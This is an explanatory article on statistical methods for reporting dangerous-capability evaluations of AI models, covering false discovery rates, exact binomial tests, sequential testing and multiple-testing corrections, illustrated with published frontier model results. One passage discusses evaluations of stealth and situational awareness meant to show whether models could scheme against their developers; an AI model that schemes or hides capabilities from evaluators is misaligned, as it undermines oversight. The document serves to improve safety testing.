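# Reporting many dangerous-capability evaluations at once: confidence levels or local false discovery rates

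## What a flag means and why the base rate matters

Before releasing a new AI model, many developers test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or doing AI research unaided. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of industry practice, describes the usual procedure as a variety of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do in some domain) followed by an analysis of the results. A *battery* is a set of evaluations that a developer runs on one model and reports together. A *flag* is a test result that the evaluator reports as a sign that a capability is present.

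Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results from several dangerous-capability evaluations. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from one version of a benchmark and none of the 13 in the next version. It also solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 in stealth. The company sets "alert thresholds" that work much like flags. A model that crosses one may have reached a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached that level. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could not at first rule out that this model had reached the dangerous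 level, but decided after further analysis that it had not.

Because flags are provisional, anyone who receives a list of them will want to know how many are real. Suppose the list has a dozen entries, each from a test that wrongly flags an absent capability about 2.5% of the time. The reader can't infer from that error rate alone what share of the entries are real. The share may be close to 97.5% or far from it, depending on how common real capabilities are in the battery, which no single test measures.

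### One test and its error rates

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for one capability by giving it 50 independent attempts at a task that represents that capability. A model without the capability still succeeds occasionally, by luck or because the grader is lenient, so "absent" here means a success rate of 10% and "present" means 30%. The evaluator raises a flag at 10 or more successes. If the capability is absent, the model averages 5 successes and is flagged in 2.45% of cases; if it is present, the model averages 15 and is flagged in about 96% of cases.

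The *null hypothesis* is the default claim that a test tries to reject, which in this example is that the capability is absent. For AI models it is usually a claim about how often something happens. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, give the example that a model runs past 100 words at most 20% of the time when a user asks for a summary of a famous novel. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true. It is 0.0245 for exactly 10 successes and below 0.0001 for 15. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that the p-value depends on every assumption behind the test, not just the null hypothesis. In an AI evaluation, a faulty grader can therefore produce a small p-value as easily as a real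 capability can. *Power* is the probability that the test raises a flag when the capability is present, here 96%.

The *confidence level* of the test is one minus its error rate for absent capabilities, or 97.55%. Some statisticians also use an *observed confidence level*, which is the confidence in a hypothesis based only on the test's own data, ignoring how common such cases are. In this setting, the observed confidence level of the null hypothesis equals the p-value. Bickel (2018) shows this for a very similar kind of test in *Small-scale inference*.

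Unlike these numbers, the *base rate* depends on the rest of the battery. It is the share of capabilities in the battery that are present, written π1, and the share absent is π0 = 1 − π1. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false flags among the flags a procedure raises. The *local false discovery rate* (LFDR) is the probability, for a single flag, that the capability is absent given its own test result and the base rate.

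The error rate of a test is easily confused with the false discovery rate, because both can be "5%". *Nonparametric methods for the analysis of single-color pathogen microarrays*, an article on chips that detect viruses, explains the difference clearly. With a 5% cutoff on the p-value, up to 5% of the viruses that are truly absent may be listed as found, whereas with a 5% limit on false discoveries, up to 5% of the viruses on the list may be absent. A reader who has the list cares about the second percentage, because its denominator is the number of viruses on the list.

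### The same test in four batteries

Suppose the battery covers 100 capabilities and the evaluator tests each one this way. The rows differ only in how many of the capabilities are really present.

| Capabilities present, out of 100 | Expected real flags | Expected false flags | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 56% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 19% |
| 50 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 2.5% |
| 90 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3% |

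The last column comes from a single fraction:

false share = (π0 × 0.0245) / (π0 × 0.0245 + π1 × 0.96)

The test has the same quality in every row. Yet a flag from a battery with two real capabilities is more likely false than true, while in a battery with 90 real ones an evaluator could go through several hundred flags before meeting a false one. (The column divides expected counts. The FDR in its strict definition averages the false share over many repetitions of the battery, which gives about 50% instead of 56% in the top row and makes little difference further down.)

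The nominal error rate of 2.45% equals the share of flags that are false only when the base rate is about 50.4%. If power is close to 100% and half the capabilities in a battery are present, each present capability yields about one true flag and each absent one yields an average of 0.0245 false flags, so the false share is close to 2.45%. The nominal rate understates the false share at base rates below 50.4% and overstates it at higher ones.

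Power matters too, though less than the base rate in this example. If the model succeeded on only 20% of attempts at the capabilities it has, the test would catch about 56% of them, and with ten present, the share of flags that are false would rise from 19% to 28%. When the base rate is high, the absence of a flag is less reliable. With 90 capabilities present, the test misses between three and four of them, and about 27% of the capabilities without a flag are present.

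The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, describes a test for mild cognitive impairment, which affects about 1% of the population. The test detects 80% of people who have the condition and correctly clears 95% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, it detects 80 of the 100 who are impaired and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 who are not, so 86% of the positives are false. Colquhoun applies the same calculation to experiments. With the usual 5% cutoff and 80% power, 36% of "significant" results are false if one tested effect in ten is real, but only 6% are false if half are real.

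Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objected to that range, calling the figure of one in ten "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science. They disputed the assumed figure, not the calculation, and conceded that they had no more idea than Colquhoun of the true value. Much of the argument over how far to trust a positive result is likewise about assumptions rather than arithmetic. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had already listed the ratio of true to null relationships in a field, the power of the studies and their bias among the factors that determine whether a finding is true.

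### Why counting the tests is not enough

Running more tests doesn't raise the share of flags that are false if the same fraction of capabilities is present, because false and real flags increase in proportion. A battery of 1,000 capabilities with 100 present would have the same false share, 19%, as a battery of 100 with 10 present.

Bickel gives an extreme example with only one test. Between 1 and 100 of a million populations have a real effect, and a researcher measures one population chosen at random. The measurement is two standard deviations above zero, exactly where measurements of a real effect would be centred. The p-value is 2.28%, but the probability that the null hypothesis is true is at least 99.93%, because real effects are so rare. Correcting for multiple tests would not help, because there is only one test. Colquhoun (2015) points out in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra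 (2015)* that all such corrections return the plain p-value when applied to a single experiment.

In genetics, for example, early "candidate gene" studies each tested only a small number of genetic variants for a link with disease, yet they produced an alarming number of findings that other researchers could not reproduce. Bickel attributes this to the small proportion of variants related to a given disease (between one in a million and one in ten thousand, on the estimate he uses), which does not depend on how many variants a study tests.

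High false shares like the one in the top row of the table also occur in work on AI models. Madras and colleagues studied systems in which one model proposes patterns in another's behaviour and then reports those it has apparently found. Without statistical control, the methods they tried had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95. These figures do not carry over to dangerous-capability batteries, because the systems they studied generate hypotheses as they go along, whereas the designers of a battery fix theirs beforehand.

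Readers are unlikely to make the adjustment themselves. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that people at every level of training mistake a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true. In one survey in the review, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. The review's participants had some statistical education, while some readers of a safety report have none.

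### Two ways to answer

One of the two numbers an evaluator could report beside each flag is the test's own confidence level. A capability with 10 successes has an observed confidence level of 0.0245 for the null hypothesis, so the evaluator would report the capability as almost certainly real. This method doesn't require knowing anything about the other capabilities or guessing how many are real.

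The other candidate is the LFDR, the chance that a capability with a particular score is absent. In the battery with 10 capabilities present and 90 absent, about 0.4 present and 1.4 absent capabilities are expected to score exactly 10, so a capability with that score has a 78% chance of being absent. At 15 successes the chance is about 0.4%. The 19% in the table averages over all the flags, strong and weak. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) shows that, in general, the false discovery rate beyond a cutoff is the average of the local rates there, and that a result right at the cutoff normally has a higher local rate than this average. An evaluator who wrote "19% of our flags are probably false" would be right about the list as a whole, but the figure greatly understates the chance that the weakest flag is false.

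The gap between 2.45% and 78% comes partly from the low base rate and partly from weak evidence at the cutoff. Ten successes are only about two and a half times as likely when the capability is present as when it is absent. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, finds a similar ratio for ordinary experiments, where a p-value of exactly 0.05 is about three times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. To reduce the false positive risk to 5% with such evidence, the experimenter would have to be 87% sure before the experiment that the effect was real.

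The LFDR looks like the better answer because it is a probability of what the reader asks about, but calculating it requires the base rate, which no evaluator knows. The 78% assumed that ten capabilities were present. If 50 had been present, the same ten successes would have meant a 28% chance of absence. *MultipleTesting.com*, an article on statistical software for life scientists, recommends the local rate for following up a single gene but warns that it is difficult to estimate precisely. Since a confidence level doesn't account for the base rate and an LFDR may rest on a bad estimate of it, the choice depends on which number is closer in practice to the truth about whether the capability is present. Bickel compared the two by that standard and found that which one does better changes with the base rate.

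His comparison, like most of the statistics behind it, comes from genomics and proteomics, the large-scale study of genes and proteins. Efron developed his account around microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. His main example compares 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 men with prostate cancer. Bickel used the levels of 20 proteins in the blood of women with and without breast cancer, a number much closer to the size of an AI battery. Efron assumes that at least 90% of the genes are null, which is reasonable when investigators search a large part of the genome for a few genes worth studying. But the designers of a dangerous-capability battery choose capabilities they fear the model may have. The two cybersecurity results for Gemini 3 Pro, 11 of 12 and 0 of 13, count solved challenges rather than capabilities present, but they give an evaluator little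 reason to adopt Efron's 90% figure.

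## Turning each evaluation into a test

To turn a count such as 11 solved challenges out of 12 into a p-value, an evaluator has to decide what success rate would mean that the capability is absent, how many attempts the model gets and what counts as one attempt. The same count can give very different p-values depending on these choices, so the evaluator should make them before running the evaluation.

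### Choosing the success rates

*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that treating a benchmark score as evidence of a capability assumes a theory of what the capability is. For a simple test, that theory consists of two success rates, such as the 10% for "absent" and 30% for "present" in the earlier example of 50 attempts.

The rate for "absent" depends on how often a model could succeed without the capability. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing alone gives 25%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, working without human guidance, found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. No model does that by luck, so the rate for "absent" is practically zero, and one genuine success is enough to reject "absent". *What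 AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes more generally that a success sets a lower bound on a system's capabilities, which may be much greater.

The success rate that counts as "present" depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry easily and immediately see whether each attempt worked needs only a low success rate. At 1% per attempt, 200 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. But a model that is right 1% of the time is of little use to a novice following laboratory instructions, who may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Using one pair of rates for a whole battery of evaluations would therefore be odd.

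### The exact binomial test

Suppose the model makes n independent attempts, each with the same success rate, and succeeds k times. If r is the highest success rate that still counts as "absent", the p-value is the probability of k or more successes at rate r:

p-value = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n attempts succeed. In the earlier example, the terms from 10 upwards sum to the 0.0245 already given, and including the term for 9 raises the sum to 0.058. The calculation is exact, with no bell-curve approximation, so it works for small numbers too.

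The test requires the number of attempts to be fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator computes the p-value after every attempt and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. A model with a 10% success rate would be falsely flagged if it succeeded on two of its first three attempts, or on three of its first eight. The chance of one or the other is 5.4%, which already exceeds the permitted 5% by the eighth attempt, with 42 left.

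### Ruling a capability out

A small p-value is evidence that a model has the capability, but a large one is not evidence that the model lacks it. If a model fails all five attempts, the p-value is 1, the largest possible, but a model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail five in a row in 17% of cases.

To claim that a capability is absent, an evaluator has to test the opposite null hypothesis, that the capability is present with a success rate of at least 30%. The p-value is then the probability of getting that few successes or fewer if the true rate is exactly 30%. For 9 successes in 50 attempts it is 0.040, which is low enough to reject a 30% rate at the usual 5% level. The evaluator can run both tests on the same data, and the cutoffs below keep each test's error rate under 5%.

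| Attempts | Flag at | Rule out at | Undecided | Chance of a flag if the rate is 30% | Chance of ruling out if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 or more | never | 0 to 2 | 16% | 0% |
| 10 | 4 or more | 0 | 1 to 3 | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 2 or fewer | 3 or 4 | 76% | 68% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 9 or fewer | none | 96% | 98% |

The last two columns give the power of the two tests. With ten attempts per capability, most results would fall in the undecided range, and a report that listed only flags would make them look reassuring. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

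Bukkapatnam and Karuturi study this reversed test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They observe that developers readily show that a model can do something, but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot do something at a rate that matters for policy. They derive exact tests for the claim that a model's true success rate is below a chosen threshold, with power curves that plot the chance of establishing the claim against the true rate. They also adapt the tests to several capabilities at once, using the Bonferroni and Simes corrections. When they applied these tools to published data, several widely cited evaluations with negative results had too little power at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims.

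Suppose a policy claim implies that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the model would fail all of 50 attempts 61% of the time, so even 50 failures in 50 attempts can't rule that rate out. The evaluator needs at least 299 attempts without a success. Even then, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once about 26% of the time, and the test would not support the claim. An evaluator who wants more power has to plan for more attempts and allow a success or two.

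The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate. After zero successes in n attempts, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 attempts and 1% for 299. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) presents this formula as the counterpart of the exact test. An upper bound is often more useful in a report than a p-value because readers can compare it with whatever threshold they think matters.

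Testing for very rare behaviour takes an impractical number of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) studies how much evidence a "clean sheet", a set of prompts with no harmful output, provides. Kaur compares a given harm rate with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean sheet on 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If the higher rate is 0.1%, a clean sheet on 520 prompts is still 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it provides almost no evidence. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

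Making the test more discriminating is another remedy, and usually a more efficient one than adding attempts. Kaur points out that the value of a negative result depends on how differently the test turns out for safe and unsafe models. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time when the capability is present and 10% when it is absent, one failure multiplies the odds that it is absent by nine. With rates of 30% and 10%, it takes about nine failures in a row to shift the odds as much. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time in either case provides no evidence. Evaluators running a battery can therefore save many attempts by working to draw out a model's full ability, or by developing tasks that a model without the capability would hardly ever complete.

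### Stopping early

Some attempts take hours of computing, and an evaluator may not want to run all 50 when the first dozen look decisive. Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt without exceeding the planned error rates. It keeps a running score that compares how likely the results so far would be under each of two possible success rates.

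To decide between success rates of 30% and 10%, the evaluator keeps a score, adding log(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25, for each failure and subtracting log(3), or about 1.10, for each success. To keep both error rates at about 5%, the evaluator stops testing when the score reaches plus or minus log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The evaluator rules the capability out after 12 straight failures and flags it after three straight successes. If there is one early success, ruling it out takes 17 failures instead of 12.

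A test with a fixed number of attempts needs at least 41 to keep both error rates under 5%. Under Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs an average of about 23 attempts if the true rate is 10% and 17 if it is 30%. These figures are slightly too low because the score usually overshoots the boundary. The saving is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's result that their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But an evaluator who stops early can't put the final count into the ordinary binomial formula, which assumes a fixed number of attempts, so the report should give the stopping rule along with the count.

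### What the published counts can support

Developers' reports rarely give data in the form these tests need. The Gemini 3 Pro results from November 2025 are too old to show what current models can do, but their form is typical. The table treats each challenge as a single attempt. Each bound is calculated separately at 95% confidence, and each p-value is for the null hypothesis that the success rate is 10%.

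| Challenges | Solved | p-value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, first version | 11 of 12 | below 0.0001 | 66% | 99.6% |
| Cybersecurity, second version | 0 of 13 | 1 | 0% | 21% |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 | 0.09 | 8% | 56% |
| Stealth | 1 of 4 | 0.34 | 1% | 75% |

Even taken at face value, three of the four rows provide little evidence. A score of zero of 13 is compatible with a model that can solve one in five challenges of that kind, and the stealth result is compatible with almost any level of ability.

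The bounds also can't be taken at face value, because the challenges differ in difficulty and so are not repeated trials of one rate. If the 12 challenges were a random sample from a large pool, the bounds would still hold for the average over the pool. But Google DeepMind picked the 12 hardest of 50 challenges in the first version, and wrote the second version to be harder still. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts statistical predictions about other tasks drawn from the same set, but notes that real-world tasks do not come from such a set. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, works out when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. When the tests span several environments, the number required depends on how much the environments differ.

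"Solved" needs a closer look too. In the cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any of them succeeded. If the model has a 1% chance per attempt, it will solve a challenge 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. So the figure of 11 of 12 depends on how many attempts the company allowed, and without the number for each challenge nobody can recover the success rates behind it. The count of zero is more informative than it looks, for the same reason. If each of the 13 challenges had at least ten attempts, the model failed at least 130 times. (Two of the 11 solved challenges involved unintended shortcuts, which Google DeepMind counted after its experts judged that the model could probably have solved them properly. Without them the lower bound falls from 66% to 47%.)

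In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues gave every model 50 attempts at each situational awareness challenge and counted the challenge as passed if more than 20% of attempts succeeded, which means at least 11. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a challenge would pass it by luck only 0.9% of the time. If a model passes three of 11 challenges, the p-value depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds on at most 10% of attempts at each of these challenges, the p-value is about 0.0001, because even one lucky pass would be unusual. If the null hypothesis is that the model can pass at most 10% of all challenges of this kind, the p-value is 0.09. An evaluator could defend either hypothesis, but only the first leads to a flag at the 5% level.

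Phuong and colleagues wanted to show the opposite, that models lack the abilities they would need to scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers do not share. They consider the argument sound as long as a model passes fewer than 9 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges or fewer than 4 of the 5 stealth challenges. If a capable model would pass 80% of such challenges, the probability of it passing three or fewer out of 11 is 0.0002, and that of it passing one or none out of four is 0.027. A small set of challenges can thus support the claim that a model lacks an ability, provided that a model with the ability would pass most of them. But if a capable model might pass only half, the two probabilities rise to 0.11 and 0.31, and neither result rules out the ability. Phuong and colleagues call their constants "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". The stealth results are also uncertain because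 a pass depends on a comparison with human participants, and some challenges had only five.

Reports from autumn 2026 have the same form, with higher scores. On a benchmark of attacks on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. Astra succeeded on four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies, so its overall rate of 45% describes none of these groups well. Irregular, a security lab that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, but none of the seven in the hardest class. A bound based on all 226 would be narrow but uninformative about that class, where zero of seven leaves an upper bound of 35%.

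Irregular also ran ten tests of long, multi-step attacks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Both figures are useful for constructing a statistical test, because the number solved at least once reflects what a patient attacker could eventually get out of the model, while the average success rate is closer to what a single attempt would achieve.

### Clustered attempts

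Making many attempts at each challenge does not make up for having few challenges. Suppose the 50 attempts in the earlier example were ten attempts at each of five challenges, and that the model either always or never solves a given challenge. Suppose also that it can solve 10% of all such challenges, so the capability counts as absent. The evaluator will see ten or more successes whenever the model can solve at least one of the five challenges, which happens 41% of the time. The binomial formula, which treats the 50 attempts as independent, would put the false-flag rate at 2.45%.

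Real attempts are rarely so extreme, but the total carries less information whenever attempts at the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per challenge and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per challenge and a correlation of 0.2, 50 attempts give about as much information as 18 independent ones. An evaluator who can run only 50 attempts and wants to generalise beyond the challenges at hand should therefore prefer 50 challenges with one attempt each. If that is impossible, it is safer to score each challenge as a single pass or fail and test the number of passes.

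New challenges do not remove every shared influence. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents and separated the effects of the model, the task and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. It measured how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where reliability was limited mainly by how few scaffolds the data covered, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.1. This finding is about rankings, but in tests of a single capability, all attempts made with one scaffold also share its weaknesses. A negative result from a single scaffold is therefore evidence about the model in that scaffold, and a bound computed from it should be labelled as applying to that combination.

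### Coarse p-values

With few attempts, only a few p-values are possible. For four challenges with a null rate of 10%, they are 1, 0.34, 0.052, 0.004 and 0.0001. An evaluator who uses a 5% cutoff will not flag two successes out of four, because the p-value is 0.052. With ten attempts, the evaluator can flag at three successes and accept an error rate of 7%, or flag at four and get 1.3%. The stricter cutoff lowers power at a 30% success rate from 62% to 35%. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) notes that, in general, there may be no cutoff on the count with exactly the intended error rate, and that a test restricted to such cutoffs can lose power. The practical solution is to consider the available cutoffs when choosing the number of attempts, and to report the test's actual error rate instead of the nominal 5%.

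Approximate methods hide this coarseness and can give misleading results. The usual standard error for 0 of 13 is zero, as if the success rate were known exactly. Bootstrapping the 13 results also gives zero, since every resample consists of 13 failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are too small in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and advises against bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, which would exclude all four Gemini 3 Pro counts. That minimum seems too strict for an exact test, which remains valid with four attempts as long as they are independent, but a test with so few attempts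 can establish little.

Coarseness also matters when an evaluator pools p-values across a battery to estimate how many capabilities are present. Standard methods assume that the p-values of absent capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But with ten attempts and a null rate of 10%, 35% of absent capabilities have a p-value of exactly 1, and none can have a p-value between 0.65 and 1.

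## Reporting by confidence level and correcting for many tests

The simplest report by confidence level gives only a p-value for each capability, such as 0.0245 for 10 successes in 50 attempts. A *confidence distribution* gives more information because it spreads 100% confidence over all possible success rates instead of testing just one.

### Confidence distributions

To build a confidence distribution from a count, the evaluator takes each possible success rate r and calculates the probability of at least the observed number of successes at that rate. This probability is the confidence that the true rate is r or lower, and it rises from 0 to 1 as r increases. With 10 successes in 50 attempts, it is 0.0245 at a rate of 10% and 0.960 at 30%. The evaluator can therefore report about 2.5% confidence that the rate is at most 10%, 4% that it is above 30%, and 93.5% that it lies in between. Most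 of the confidence falls between the rates chosen for "absent" and "present", which a bare flag would not show.

*Confidence distribution (CD)* (2007) sets two requirements for a confidence distribution. For any set of data, it must be a continuous cumulative distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity. Over repeated samples, its value at the true quantity must be uniform between 0 and 1. The range between its 5% and 95% points therefore contains the true quantity in 90% of repeated experiments. Confidence distributions built from counts meet the second requirement only approximately, because counts are whole numbers. After 10 successes, the reversed test for a rate of at least 30% gives a p-value of 0.079, which includes the probability of exactly 10 successes. Without that probability, the p-value would be 0.040.

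A confidence distribution looks like a Bayesian posterior distribution but uses no prior. One review, *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (2012), objects that a probability distribution on a fixed quantity makes no sense in frequentist statistics. The usual defence is that the distribution is only a compact record of confidence intervals at every level. That defence is sound, but it depends on readers not mistaking "2.5% confidence that the capability is absent" for a 2.5% probability. The surveys of how people read p-values suggest that many would make this mistake.

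### When confidence in the null equals the p-value

Bickel wanted to know whether the level of a protein differs between patients and healthy women in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the difference is exactly zero. A confidence distribution that covers both positive and negative differences gives zero confidence to any single value, so the confidence in the null hypothesis is 0% whatever the data.

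Bickel avoids this by using the size of the difference and ignoring its sign. The confidence that the size is at most θ is then the probability of getting a test statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true size is θ. At θ = 0 this is the ordinary two-sided p-value, and because a size can't be negative, all of that confidence goes to a difference of exactly zero. In a large sample, a test statistic of 2 gives the null hypothesis 4.6% confidence, whereas the signed version of the analysis gives it none.

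Whether a p-value equals the confidence in a hypothesis therefore depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. Bickel notes in *Estimating the null distribution for conditional inference and genome-scale screening* that a two-sided p-value does not usually equal the confidence in a point hypothesis. This is mostly not a problem for AI evaluations, because "absent" covers a range of success rates, such as 0 to 10%, and the confidence in that range is the one-sided p-value.

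The method guarantees that if a capability is absent, the confidence in its absence will be 5% or less in at most 5% of repeated tests. As the earlier batteries showed, this guarantee does not limit the share of flags that are false. Bickel also argues that confidence levels deserve to be taken seriously because someone who treats them as degrees of certainty and minimises expected loss will make coherent decisions. But coherent decisions can still rest on inaccurate confidence levels, and how inaccurate they are depends on the base rate.

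### Limiting the chance of any false flag

If all 100 capabilities in a battery are absent and the tests are independent, each with an error rate of 2.45%, the evaluator will raise at least one false flag 92% of the time. This probability is called the family-wise error rate, and several corrections keep it below a chosen level, such as 5%.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, m, and flags only p-values at or below that cutoff. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5% however the tests are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances. But the stricter cutoff can miss more real capabilities. With 100 capabilities the cutoff is 0.0005, which requires 14 successes in 50 attempts instead of 10. The test then detects 67% of capabilities with a 30% success rate, down from 96%.

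*Holm's* method gives the same guarantee and sometimes raises more flags. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, flagging each capability until a p-value exceeds its cutoff. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose m0 capabilities are absent. When the method raises its first false flag, none of these m0 has been flagged yet, so at least m0 p-values remain and the cutoff is at most 0.05/m0. The chance that any of the m0 p-values is that small is at most 5%. Holm's method also flags everything that Bonferroni flags, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

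The *Simes* test checks whether the battery contains any real capability. It multiplies each p-value by m divided by its rank and takes the smallest result. Suppose a battery has four capabilities, each with 10 successes and a p-value of 0.0245. Bonferroni multiplies 0.0245 by four and gets 0.098, so neither it nor Holm's method flags any of them. Simes gives 0.0245, which is low enough to conclude that at least one capability is present, but it doesn't identify which. Hochberg's procedure builds on Simes to make individual claims by applying Holm's cutoffs starting from the largest p-value, and here it flags all four. The added power depends on the tests being independent or positively related in certain ways, an assumption that Bonferroni and Holm don't need.

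### Limiting the share of false flags

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, described by Wang and Ramdas (2020) in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, limits the false discovery rate. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a cutoff of 0.05 × k/m. The evaluator then finds the last p-value at or below its cutoff and flags that capability and all those ranked before it. A cutoff of t flags at most about m × t absent capabilities, so if it produces R flags, the false share is at most about m × t/R. The procedure uses the most lenient cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 5%.

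The table shows the results of the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections, both at 5%, for eight capabilities, each tested with 50 attempts against a null rate of 10%.

| Successes | p-value | Holm cutoff | Holm flag | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00007 | 0.0063 | yes | 0.0063 | yes |
| 13 | 0.0010 | 0.0071 | yes | 0.0125 | yes |
| 12 | 0.0032 | 0.0083 | yes | 0.0188 | yes |
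| 11 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.0250 | yes |
| 10 | 0.0245 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0313 | yes |
| 9 | 0.058 | 0.0167 | no | 0.0375 | no |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.0250 | no | 0.0438 | no |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.0500 | no | 0.0500 | no |

Bonferroni flags the first three. Benjamini–Hochberg flags five, the same number as an uncorrected 5% cutoff, which is reasonable when most of the p-values in a battery are small.

If the battery were ten times as large, with the same mix of results, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag the same proportion, 50 of 80, but Holm would flag only the ten capabilities with 15 successes. If the evaluator instead added 12 capabilities with no sign of success to the original eight, Benjamini–Hochberg would drop the capability with 10 successes and keep four flags, while Holm would keep two. Benjamini–Hochberg's results depend on how common small p-values are, which is indirect evidence about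 the base rate, while Holm's depend mainly on the number of tests.

According to Wang and Ramdas, if the tests are independent, or positively dependent in a particular sense, the false discovery rate is at most 5% times the share of capabilities that are absent. If half are absent, the limit is 2.5%. To keep the guarantee under arbitrary dependence, the evaluator must divide the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This variant is called Benjamini–Yekutieli. For eight tests the divisor is 2.72, and the variant flags only three capabilities in the table, no more than Bonferroni does.

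Some corrections estimate the dependence between tests and adjust for it. In simulations of small AI evaluations comparing models or prompts, Arawjo found simple corrections overly conservative when the comparisons shared test items. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which takes correlations into account. The tests in a dangerous-capability battery usually have different items, so its advantage over simple corrections would probably be smaller there.

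Corrections also apply when an evaluator wants to rule capabilities out, the case for which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derived theirs. If a developer tests 20 capabilities, lists those that pass as having success rates below 1%, and wants at most a 5% chance of any mistake in the list, Bonferroni raises the requirement for each from 299 attempts without a success to 597. But a developer needs no correction if it claims only that all 20 rates are below 1%, and makes that claim only if there are no successes in 299 attempts at each capability. If the claim is false, at least one capability has a rate of 1% or more, and the chance of seeing no successes in 299 attempts at that capability is at most 5%.

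### Why a correction is not a base rate

With a single test, m and the rank are both 1, so Bonferroni, Holm, Simes and Benjamini–Hochberg all return the plain p-value. For 10 successes, that is 0.0245, regardless of how many capabilities in the group are real. But the chance that the tested capability is absent is 28% if half the group are real and 78% if a tenth are.

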